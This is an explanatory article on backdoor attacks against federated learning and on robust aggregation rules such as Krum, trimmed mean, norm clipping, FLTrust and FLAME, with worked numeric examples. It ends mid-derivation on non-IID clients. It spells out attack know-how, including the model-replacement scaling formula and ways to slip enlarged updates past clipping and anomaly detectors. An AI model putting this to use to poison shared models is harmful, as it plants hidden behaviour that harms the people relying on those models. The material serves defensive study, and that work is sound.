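# Robust aggregation against backdoors in federated learning when clients' data differ

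## Federated learning, backdoors and clients whose data differ

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called its update. The server combines the updates into one change to the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google has since used it for next-word prediction on Android, Apple for Siri, and groups of hospitals and banks for medical and fraud-detection models. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical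 Federated Learning*, gives medical records as the classic case, because there may be many patients but their records sit in separate health systems that cannot easily pool them.

Because the data never leave the clients, the server cannot check them. A malicious client can plant a hidden behaviour in the shared model by training on false examples or making up an update. Robust aggregation rules, such as Krum, norm clipping and FLTrust, defend against this by rejecting suspicious updates or limiting their influence. Most of these rules rely on honest clients sending similar updates, but honest clients often send different ones when their data differ.

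### One training round

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the current parameters $w_t$. It picks a random set $S$ of $m$ clients and sends them $w_t$. Each chosen client $i$ trains for a few passes over its own data, in the ordinary way, and arrives at new parameters $w_i$. It returns its update, $\Delta_i = w_i - w_t$. The server then averages the updates and adds the average to the model. McMahan and colleagues named this procedure Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

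$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,\Delta_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of training examples that client $i$ holds and $n_S$ is the total over the chosen clients, so a client with 1,000 examples counts for twice as much as a client with 500. The unweighted version gives every client the same say:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{m} \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i$$

The factor $\eta$ is the server's learning rate; at $\eta = 1$ the server adds the plain mean.

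The choice between the two matters for security because in the weighted version the server usually has to trust the $n_i$ each client reports. If nine honest clients hold 500 examples each and a tenth falsely reports 4,500, the tenth gets half the total weight. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, uses equal weights for this reason. It also reports that published studies differ in which version they use, so "FedAvg" may refer to different baselines in different papers.

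McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging separately trained models works, using two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg ensures that clients start from the same parameters by sending them all $w_t$ at the start of each round.

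### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The model gives the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, and otherwise works normally. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration outside federated learning in *BadNets*. They trained a traffic-sign classifier to misread a stop sign that had a yellow Post-it note stuck to it. The classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on unaltered images.

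In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) distinguish pixel-pattern triggers, which someone has to insert into the digital image, from semantic triggers, which occur in the scene. Their examples include a model that labels green cars as birds and a keyboard model that completes "pasta from Astoria is" with a word of the attacker's choice. An honest user can set off a semantic trigger without knowing it exists.

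An untargeted attack, by contrast, makes the model worse on inputs in general, which anyone with a test set can see. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) studied untargeted attacks under conditions they considered realistic for deployed systems. With plain averaging and 0.1% of clients training on poisoned data, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. This result is reassuring about untargeted attacks, but it does not carry over to backdoors, because an attacker who plants one is not trying to change overall accuracy.

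Clean test accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor when few or no test images contain the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 30 green cars among the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. On test images with the same mix, a model that called every green car a bird would lose about 0.06 percentage points of accuracy, too little to notice. If the trigger were a pixel pattern, accuracy might not fall at all, because no image in an ordinary test set contains the pattern. To test for the backdoor directly, the defender would first have to guess the trigger.

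Backdoor and untargeted attacks can overlap. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) points out that a backdoor whose trigger appears in every test example is in effect an untargeted attack.

### How one update can replace the average

Plain averaging dilutes a backdoor when the attacker sends the true difference between the backdoored model and the current one. Suppose there are ten clients, one of them an attacker, and a parameter currently stands at 2.0. The model is close to convergence, so the nine honest updates roughly cancel: four clients would raise the parameter by 0.1, four would lower it by 0.1, and one would leave it unchanged. In the attacker's backdoored model, the parameter is 3.0. If the attacker sends the true difference, +1.0, the average moves by a tenth of that and the new value is 2.1. Most of the backdoor is gone, and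 later rounds will remove the rest.

But the attacker can send +10 instead of the true difference, which moves the average by 1.0 and sets the parameter to 3.0, the value the attacker wanted. Doing the same for every parameter replaces the shared model with the attacker's.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this attack and called it model replacement. To install a model $X$ against the unweighted rule above, the attacker submits

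$$\Delta_{\text{attacker}} = \frac{m}{\eta}\,(X - w_t)$$

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) gives the factor under weighted averaging as $n_S/n_i$, the inverse of the attacker's weight. An attacker who does not know the right factor can try a slightly larger one each round and check how well the backdoor works. A factor too small to replace the model fully can still leave a working backdoor.

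In their image experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had 100 clients and sampled ten per round. The server added only a hundredth of the summed updates, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. One malicious client raised the model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% in one round, without reducing accuracy on the main task. Training on poisoned data without enlarging the update did not implant the backdoor in a single round. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, an attacker controlling eight of them achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50%.

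The backdoor faded over the following rounds, but it lasted longer when the trigger was a car photographed in front of a striped wall than when it was a green car. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest this is likely because green cars are closer to the honest clients' own data, so those clients' training overwrites the backdoor.

An update a hundred times too large is easy to notice. Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, note that norm clipping, which shrinks any update above a set length, stops attackers who simply enlarge their updates. They also describe how an attacker can get around clipping by training under a constraint that keeps the enlarged update within the limit. Other attackers send ordinary-sized updates over many rounds instead of enlarging them.

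### What the attacker and the server can do

Most work on robust aggregation assumes an honest server that follows its own rule and sees each client's update separately. The attacker fully controls some of the clients, but not the server or the honest clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues specify that the attacker controls a compromised client's training data, its training procedure and settings, and the parameters it submits, and can change all of these from round to round. Dao and colleagues also let malicious clients share triggers and updates with one another. They assume the server has no clean data, which excludes FLTrust from their threat model because it needs a small clean dataset at the server.

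Studies differ on whether the attacker knows the defense. In *BackFed*, the attacker does not know how the server aggregates updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume the attacker does know, and build an attack that trains its update until it passes the server's anomaly detector. Their assumption is safer for anyone choosing an aggregation rule, because the common rules are all published.

The server also may not see individual updates. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot compare one client with another. Google's earlier system used this protocol. Daly and colleagues report that in the system that now trains models for Google's Android keyboard, phones upload encrypted training data to sealed server hardware, where the training happens. A malicious phone in such a system has no update to enlarge, though it could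 presumably still upload poisoned examples.

How many clients an attacker can plausibly control depends on who the clients are. Many papers assume 25% or more. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that for a keyboard app with about a billion installations, 25% means 250 million phones. In a consortium of ten hospitals, a single compromised member is 10% of the clients, but they think such a compromise is unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

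### How to measure an attack and a defense

The attack success rate (ASR), which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. A completely failed attack can still score above zero. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, such an attack scored 10% because a tenth of the images were birds, which was the attacker's chosen label. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The two measures should be read together because a defense can easily lower the ASR by ruining the model.

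Three further measures apply to defenses that reject whole updates. Suppose the server receives 100 updates, 10 of them malicious, and rejects 20, including 8 of the malicious ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | Share of rejected updates that were malicious | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| Recall | Share of malicious updates that the defense rejected | 8 of 10, or 80% |
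| False positive rate | Share of honest updates that the defense rejected | 12 of 90, or about 13% |

Recall means little on its own, because a server that rejected every client would score 100%. Scores also depend on which rounds are counted. Dao and colleagues compute precision and recall over rounds in which malicious clients take part, and the false positive rate over rounds in which none do. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoor defenses when clients' data differ, reports recall as the "true positive rate" and replaces the false positive rate with its complement, the share of honest clients that the defense keeps.

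### When clients' data differ

Clients' data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every client draws its examples independently from the same distribution. Each client then holds a small random sample of the whole, so honest clients' updates move the model in roughly the same direction. When the distributions differ between clients, the data are non-IID. McMahan and colleagues took this to be the normal condition of federated learning, because the data on a phone reflect one person's habits.

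Suppose ten hospitals train a model together to classify photographs of skin conditions. Nine are general hospitals that see mostly eczema and other common rashes. The tenth is a cancer centre, and most of its photographs show melanoma. Training at the cancer centre pushes the model strongly towards the melanoma label, while training at the other nine does not. The cancer centre's update therefore points in an unusual direction and may well be larger than the rest. It is also the most important update for teaching the model to recognise melanoma. A minority client is an honest client, like this one, whose data are rare among the participants.

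The cancer centre is an example of label differences, where some labels are more common at one client than at another. Feature differences arise when inputs with the same label vary, as when two people write the same word with different slant and stroke width. Quantity differences arise when clients hold different amounts of data, as a large bank and a small one would. Real clients usually show a mixture of these differences.

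Kairouz and colleagues list another kind of difference between clients' data, in which the same input has different correct labels for different clients. In next-word prediction, for example, the right next word varies with the person and the region. Ye and colleagues leave this kind out of their experiments because it is uncommon in the research, but it is the kind that most resembles a backdoor from the server's side. Somebody who honestly ends every sentence about pasta from Astoria with "delicious" trains the model in much the same way as an attacker who wants it to predict that word.

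Many defenses look for a dense crowd of honest updates and treat anything outside it as suspect. Ye and colleagues argue that this works only when the data are IID. When they are not, honest updates vary in both size and direction. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) describes how the defenses then struggle to tell whether a deviation comes from unusual data or from a backdoor. Attackers also shape their updates to look ordinary. Wang and colleagues found that attempts to filter out attackers also removed users whose data were merely diverse. A server cannot simply reject every unusual update, because, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe, learning from unusual data is the main reason to use federated learning. The question is therefore whether a server can tell a malicious client from an honest one whose data are unusual.

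## How the aggregation rules work

A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average of clients' updates with a calculation that a few malicious updates cannot easily skew. Filtering rules, such as Krum, reject whole updates that look suspicious and combine the rest. Limiting rules, such as norm clipping, keep every update but restrict how far any one client can move the model, for instance by scaling down large updates. FLAME filters the updates first and then limits those that remain.

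An example with seven clients shows how the rules differ. The model has only two parameters, so each update is a pair of numbers. Clients H1 to H5 are honest and hold similar data. X1 and X2 are malicious.

| Client | First parameter | Second parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| H2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| H3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| H4 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| H5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| X1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| X2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

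All seven updates raise the first parameter by about 1. The two attackers also raise the second parameter, which carries the backdoor in this example. The five honest updates average (1.00, 0.04), and all seven average (0.94, 0.19), so a good rule should bring the second number down from 0.19 to about 0.04.

Throughout, $n$ is the number of updates the server receives in a round, $f$ is the number of malicious clients it prepares for, and $\|\Delta_i\|$ is the length (Euclidean norm) of client $i$'s update.

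### Krum and Multi-Krum

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single malicious client can make any fixed weighted average take any value. They call such clients Byzantine, a distributed computing term for participants that may behave in any way.

Instead of averaging the updates, the server could select the one with the smallest total squared distance to the others. This fails if two attackers work together. One sends an update so distant that it pulls the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other sends that average. The average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server selects the second attacker's update.

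Krum closes this gap by ignoring distant updates. It has three steps:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours.
3. It selects the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

If $N_i$ is the set of those nearest neighbours, the score is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

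With $f = 2$, each update in the example is scored on its three nearest neighbours. For H5 these are H1, H2 and H3, each at a squared distance of 0.01, so its score is 0.03. For X1 they are X2 at 0.01, H3 at 0.17 and H5 at 0.20, so its score is 0.38.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | H5 | X1 | X2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum score | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

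Krum therefore selects H5, and the model moves by (1.0, 0.1).

Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$, so with seven clients $f$ can be at most 2. This ensures that a group of $f$ attackers is too small to supply all the neighbours used to score any one of its updates. However closely X1 and X2 copy each other, each one's score must also include its distance to two honest updates. Krum can still select an attacker's update, but only if that update is close to the honest ones.

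Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient $g$, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. It also needs the draws to be tightly packed. If $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma$ the typical deviation per parameter, the condition is

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

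For $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, $\eta$ is about 7.3, so honest updates must typically be within about a seventh of $g$'s length from $g$. Those in the example meet this condition, differing from $g$ by about a tenth of its length. But the guarantee only keeps Krum's expected output within about 49 degrees of $g$, and X1 and X2 are only about 30 and 35 degrees from the honest average. The theorem also concerns only whether training converges, which can happen even when the model has a backdoor.

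*Cronus* (2019) states the assumption more simply: benign updates lie close to each other in the parameter space.

Krum keeps one update and discards the rest, while Multi-Krum averages several. Multi-Krum has two versions. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, the server runs Krum, removes the selected update from the pool, and repeats this until it has selected $q$ updates to average. Their proof requires $n - q > 2f + 2$, which is impossible with seven clients and $f = 2$. In the simpler version, the server computes the scores once and averages the $q$ updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues mentioned this version but did not prove that it is robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) later proved a robustness property for a slightly modified form of the simpler version, for $f < n/2$ and $q$ up to $n - f$.

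With $q = 5$, the one-pass version keeps the five honest updates in the example and returns their average, (1.00, 0.04). This is the best possible result, but it depends on $f$ being correct. Multi-Krum rejects $n - q$ updates in every round, even when nobody attacks. The server does not know the number of attackers, so *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses Krum with an estimate in place of $f$.

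Krum implementations also differ in how many neighbours they count. The variant in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) discards the $f$ farthest updates, while the original discards $f + 1$. In the example, the variant counts four neighbours and selects H1 instead of H5. The difference is harmless here, but two programs described as Krum can return different models.

Krum requires a lot of computation because of its pairwise comparisons. Its running time grows as $n^2(d + \log n)$, so doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples the work.

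### Trimmed mean and median

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server takes the $n$ values that the clients propose for one parameter, sorts them, removes the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and averages the rest:

$$\Delta^{(j)} = \frac{1}{n - 2k} \sum_{i \in U_j} \Delta_i^{(j)}$$

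Here $\Delta_i^{(j)}$ is client $i$'s value for parameter $j$, and $U_j$ is the set of clients whose values remain after trimming. The server repeats this for every parameter. Yin and colleagues write the amount trimmed from each end as a fraction $\beta = k/n$, which must be below one half. $\beta$ should be at least the fraction of clients that are malicious, so that the server can remove every malicious value if all of them lie at one end.

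With the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. This rule has no setting to choose, which helps when the server doesn't know how many attackers there are.

In the example, the sorted values for the second parameter are −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. Trimming two at each end leaves three values of 0.1, so the result is 0.10. That is much closer to the honest average of 0.04 than the plain mean's 0.19. It is still too high because the trimming removed the two lowest honest values, from H4 and H1, along with the two malicious ones. For both parameters together, the trimmed mean gives (0.97, 0.10) and the median gives (1.00, 0.10).

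Both are limiting rules, because they discard individual values and never a whole client. In a model with millions of parameters, an attacker's update will usually lose some of its values and keep many others.

Yin and colleagues assume that every client's examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose each of $n$ clients holds $N$ examples and a share $\rho$ of the clients is malicious. For strongly convex losses, which have a single well-defined minimum, they show that no method can guarantee an error below about

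$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\rho + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

and that the trimmed mean reaches this limit, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of parameters. The median reaches it too if each client holds enough data. The term with $\rho$ does not shrink as more clients join, so recruiting more clients doesn't remove the attackers' influence if the malicious share stays the same.

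*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) drops the extra assumptions about the shape of the distribution and assumes only a bound on the covariance of honest gradients. Under this assumption, the error of both coordinate-wise rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters. This can make the error large for neural networks, which have many parameters.

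These results also concern a different kind of attack. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) point out in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* that Krum, the trimmed mean and the medians were designed mainly to stop attackers from ruining training altogether, not to stop backdoors.

### Norm clipping

Norm clipping restricts the length of each update and ignores its direction. The server picks a limit $M$, shrinks any longer update to that length, and averages:

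$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i} \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_i\| / M)}$$

The server halves an update of length $2M$, because the denominator is 2, and leaves an update shorter than $M$ unchanged, because the denominator is 1.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* derives this rule from a filtering rule, in which the server discards every update longer than $M$. An attacker who knows $M$ will keep its updates shorter than that, so rejecting and shrinking long updates have the same effect on that attacker. The difference is large for honest clients, because a client with unusually long updates loses its whole contribution if the server rejects them but only part of it if the server shrinks them.

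The only assumption about honest clients is that their useful updates are rarely much longer than $M$. They may point in any direction.

In the example, clipping at the median length leaves both attackers' updates unchanged. The seven lengths run from 0.91 to 1.10, with a median of 1.00, and neither X1 (0.94) nor X2 (exactly 1.00) exceeds it. The server slightly shortens H2, H4 and H5, and the result is (0.93, 0.18), barely different from the plain mean. If X2 had sent ten times its update, (8, 6), the plain mean would have moved the second parameter by 0.96, but clipping would have cut that update back to roughly (0.8, 0.6).

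With clipping, each client can move the model by at most $\eta M / n$ in a round. This stops the single-shot attack, in which one enlarged update replaces the model, but not an attack with ordinary-sized updates. If $a$ attackers take part in each of $T$ rounds and all push the model in the same direction, they can move it by up to $aT\eta M/n$, though honest updates may counteract this.

This bound holds only with equal weights, since clients can overstate how many examples they hold.

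The server can add random Gaussian noise to the clipped average. This method comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a model's parameters reveal almost nothing about any single participant. A meaningful privacy guarantee usually requires a lot of noise, which damages the model. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* uses "weak" differential privacy, which adds only enough noise to disrupt the backdoor. In its experiment on handwritten digits, one clipping limit was too loose to stop the attack alone, but adding a little noise reduced the attack's success with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The paper gives no formula for choosing the limit or the amount of noise.

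### FLTrust

Krum, the trimmed mean and the median all compare clients with one another, so they fail if attackers form the majority. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the server its own reference to compare clients with. Before training starts, the server's operator collects a small, clean "root dataset". About 100 examples can be enough, and the operator can pay people to label them. Cao and colleagues cite Google, which had employees type on its keyboard app to produce such data.

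In each round the server does the following:

1. It trains the current model on the root dataset, just as a client would, and obtains its own update $\Delta_0$.
2. It computes the cosine of the angle between each client's update and $\Delta_0$. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.
3. It sets negative cosines to zero. The result is the client's trust score, $t_i = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0))$.
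4. It rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and takes the average weighted by trust score:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j t_j} \sum_i t_i\, \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\, \Delta_i$$

The rescaling removes any gain from enlarging an update. Unlike clipping, it also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues chose this because they expect short updates to come from honest clients more often than from attackers. The server leaves its own update out of the average because the root dataset is small and may not resemble the clients' data.

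FLTrust filters out updates that point more than 90 degrees away from the reference and limits the influence of the rest. If it filters out every update, the weights add up to zero and the formula divides by zero, so an implementation needs a fallback such as skipping the round.

Suppose the server's update in the example is (1, 0). The honest clients then have trust scores between 0.99 and 1.00, while the attackers X1 and X2 have 0.85 and 0.80. The attackers keep about 25% of the total weight, hardly less than the 29% they would have under equal weights, and the result is (0.95, 0.17). FLTrust does poorly here because the attackers' updates also serve the main task, so they point mostly in the same direction as the server's update and keep most of their weight.

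Cao and colleagues prove that FLTrust keeps the distance between the learned model and the ideal one bounded for any number of malicious clients. They assume that all clients' datasets and the root dataset come from the same distribution, and that the loss is strongly convex. In their experiments, FLTrust worked as long as the root dataset did not differ too much from the clients' combined data. They also designed an attack specifically against FLTrust, but its goal was to push the model in the wrong direction overall, so it does not show how well FLTrust would resist a backdoor attacker who knows the rule.

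### FLAME

FLAME (Nguyen, Rieger et al., 2021) combines filtering, clipping and noise. Filtering removes malicious updates that point the wrong way, clipping shortens those that are too long, and noise counters those that look ordinary.

The server computes the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine, between every pair of clients. It passes these distances to HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups of points and labels the rest as outliers. For $n$ clients, Nguyen and colleagues set the minimum cluster size at $n/2 + 1$, so at most one group can qualify. The server accepts the clients in that group and rejects the rest.

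Earlier defenses sorted the updates into two groups and always rejected the smaller one. Nguyen and colleagues object to this for two reasons. If nobody attacks, the defense still rejects a group of honest updates. If attackers plant several backdoors at once, or send some random updates as decoys, a fixed number of groups can force malicious and honest updates into the same group.

The server then computes $S$, the median length of all $n$ updates, and clips each admitted update to it. Nguyen and colleagues include the rejected updates in the median deliberately. As long as most of the $n$ clients are honest, the median stays within the range of honest lengths, even if the clustering has wrongly rejected some of them. The server averages the $L$ admitted updates with equal weights and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter:

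$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i\ \text{admitted}} \Delta_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \lambda S$$

Because $S$ falls as training converges, the clipping limit and the noise fall with it. The factor $\lambda$ has to be small because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. In a model with a million parameters, it is about a thousand times $\sigma$.

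In the example, no two honest updates are more than about 12 degrees apart, while X1 is about 26 degrees from the nearest honest one. An idealised clustering step keeps the five honest clients and excludes both attackers, though the real algorithm can separate them less cleanly with only seven points. After clipping at 1.00, the average of the remaining updates is (0.98, 0.04), before noise is added.

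Nguyen and colleagues' tests show why they combine clustering, clipping and noise. They simulated 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, training a model to detect intrusions in the network traffic of household devices. When they used noise alone, they needed $\sigma = 0.10$ to remove the backdoor completely, and main-task accuracy fell to 54.2%. When they applied clustering and clipping first, noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

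In another test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a different share of its data so that their models filled the gap between honest and malicious ones. The backdoor always worked against clustering alone but never against all of FLAME. FLAME's clipping and noise stopped the backdoor rather than its clustering, since only 5.68% of the models it rejected were malicious.

The theory behind the noise is incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues treat a model with enough differential privacy as free of backdoors, and use $S$ to estimate how much noise this requires. They prove part of their argument only for linear models and rely on experiments for neural networks.

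The FLAME paper describes its method as free of assumptions about how data vary between clients. However, the method does assume that most clients are honest. Its clustering step also depends on how similar their updates are, because a cluster with more than half of the clients is likely to be the honest one only if most honest clients' updates point in similar directions.

Nguyen and colleagues describe FLAME's clustering as a comparison of updates, which can mislead implementers because the algorithm computes the cosines between the clients' whole models, $w_t + \Delta_i$. All of these models share $w_t$, which is usually much longer than any update, so the angles between them are much smaller than those between the updates, and the ranking of clients can differ.

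### Geometric median, FoolsGold and robust learning rate

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) proposed RFA, which replaces the average with the geometric median. This is the point $z$ with the smallest weighted sum of distances to all the updates, $\sum_i \alpha_i \|z - \Delta_i\|$, where $\alpha_i$ is client $i$'s weight. The average minimises squared distances instead, so one distant update shifts it much more. To find $z$, the server starts from a guess, gives each client the weight $\alpha_i / \max(\nu, \|z - \Delta_i\|)$, takes the weighted average as the new guess, and repeats. The small constant $\nu$ prevents division by zero. About three repetitions are enough in practice. RFA is a limiting rule and withstands corruption of just under half the total weight, but the weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the dataset sizes that clients report. The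 proof that training converges assumes that every client has the same data distribution. In the seven-client example, the geometric median falls exactly on H5, at (1.0, 0.1).

Unlike the usual rules, FoolsGold, from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), treats similarity between clients as the warning sign. It targets an attacker who joins under many false identities, called sybils, which all train towards the same backdoor. The server adds up each client's updates over all past rounds and computes the cosine between every pair of totals, using the parameters that matter most to the model's output. A client that closely resembles another gets a low weight, down to zero, and a client that resembles no other keeps its full weight. A correction called pardoning raises the weight of honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. FoolsGold assumes that honest clients differ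 from one another more than the attackers do, so it suits non-IID data and fails when honest data are alike. In the example, H2 and H5 are only half a degree apart and X1 and X2 about five degrees, so on a single round's updates FoolsGold would treat the wrong pair as sybils. A lone attacker has no sybils to resemble, and the paper recommends adding a rule such as Multi-Krum for that case. Storing the histories takes memory, and *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients.

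Robust learning rate (RLR), the rule that Ozdayi and colleagues propose, takes a vote on each parameter. A client votes +1 if its update raises the parameter and −1 if it lowers it. If the votes on parameter $j$ are lopsided enough, the server applies the average as usual, and otherwise it applies the average with the opposite sign:

$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left| \sum_i \operatorname{sgn}\big(\Delta_i^{(j)}\big) \right| \geq \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

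The reasoning is that a backdoor needs changes that only the attackers vote for, so reversing contested changes moves the model away from it. With $n$ clients and $f$ attackers, Ozdayi and colleagues put the threshold $\theta$ between $f + 1$ and $n - f$, which is 3 to 5 in the example. On the second parameter, H1 abstains and H4 votes against, so the votes add up to 4. At $\theta = 5$ the server moves that parameter by −0.19 instead of +0.19, and at $\theta = 4$ RLR changes nothing. RLR assumes that honest clients agree on the direction of the changes that matter. If they disagree, the server reverses those changes too. RLR doesn't reject any clients, and a server can combine it with clipping or with another way of averaging.

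### The results side by side

| Rule | Type | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the honest clients only | (ideal) | (1.00, 0.04) |
| Plain mean | None | (0.94, 0.19) |
| Krum, $f = 2$ | Filtering | (1.00, 0.10) |
| Multi-Krum, keeping five | Filtering | (1.00, 0.04) |
| Trimmed mean, $k = 2$ | Limiting | (0.97, 0.10) |
| Median | Limiting | (1.00, 0.10) |
| Clipping at the median length | Limiting | (0.93, 0.18) |
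| FLTrust, reference (1, 0) | Both | (0.95, 0.17) |
| FLAME, before noise | Both | (0.98, 0.04) |

Multi-Krum and FLAME perform best in this example because the five honest updates form a tight group and the attackers' updates lie outside it. If one honest client had unusual data, its update could also lie outside the group, and a rule that keeps only the group would reject it. Clipping and FLTrust perform worst here because the attackers send updates of ordinary length that roughly follow the main task. Both rules do much better against enlarged updates.

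### Which rules conflict with secure aggregation

Most of these rules require the server to see every client's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates, because an individual update can leak information about the client's data.

A common protocol uses masks that cancel out, as *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number for every parameter. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If two clients hold the values 3 and 5 and agree on 40, they send 43 and −35. The server can't work out either client's value from these numbers, but their sum is still 8. The protocol can recover the sum even if up to a third of the clients drop out midway.

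FedAvg needs only sums, so it works with secure aggregation unchanged. Krum and Multi-Krum don't, because they need the distances between updates. The trimmed mean and the median need the sorted values for each parameter, and FLTrust needs the angle between each client's update and the reference update. FLAME and FoolsGold need all the pairwise angles, and FoolsGold also requires the server to recognise the same client from round to round.

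The other three rules are easier to combine with secure aggregation. With norm clipping, clients can shorten their own updates before masking them, but the server needs range proofs to catch malicious clients that don't. A range proof shows cryptographically that a hidden number lies within a limit. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* suggested this approach in 2019 and described efficient range proofs as an open research problem.

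Pillutla and colleagues designed RFA for secure aggregation. Each step of its search for the geometric median is a weighted average, which the protocol can compute, and a round needs about three times as much communication as FedAvg. But each client calculates its own weight, and the server cannot check it. An attacker who lies about its weight defeats the rule, and Pillutla and colleagues say that no method built only from secure averages can withstand clients that cheat during aggregation. Their guarantee covers an attacker who poisons its data or its update and then follows the protocol.

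RLR needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs. Two rounds of secure aggregation would in principle supply both, although a malicious client could send signs that do not match its update.

Filtering rules can also run under encryption. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) builds a secure aggregation scheme around a Krum-type rule, and Nguyen and colleagues developed a version of FLAME in which the server never sees individual updates. Such schemes are harder to run than an ordinary secure sum because the underlying cryptography is most efficient for linear operations such as averaging, and filtering involves sorting and comparing, which are not linear.

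A compromise that takes fewer resources is to split the clients into groups. Some of the work in secure aggregation grows with the square of the number of clients, so *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) reports that Google's production system ran the protocol separately in each group and then combined the sums. A server that sees one sum per group could apply Krum or a median to the sums. But one attacker can contaminate a whole group, so ten attackers spread over twenty groups could spoil half of them, even if each group had a hundred members. Rejecting a group would also discard the contributions of its honest clients.

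## Why the rules misjudge clients when honest data differ

Rejecting updates far from the majority worked in the seven-client example because the five honest clients held similar data. It works less well when honest clients' data differ, because their updates spread out.

The spread is easiest to describe when clients differ only in how often each label occurs. After a single training step, an update is just the gradient times a negative constant, so it is enough to look at gradients. Let $g_c$ be the average gradient on examples of class $c$, and $p_{ic}$ the share of client $i$'s examples that belong to that class. The client's gradient is then a weighted average of the class gradients:

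$$g_i = \sum_c p_{ic}\, g_c$$

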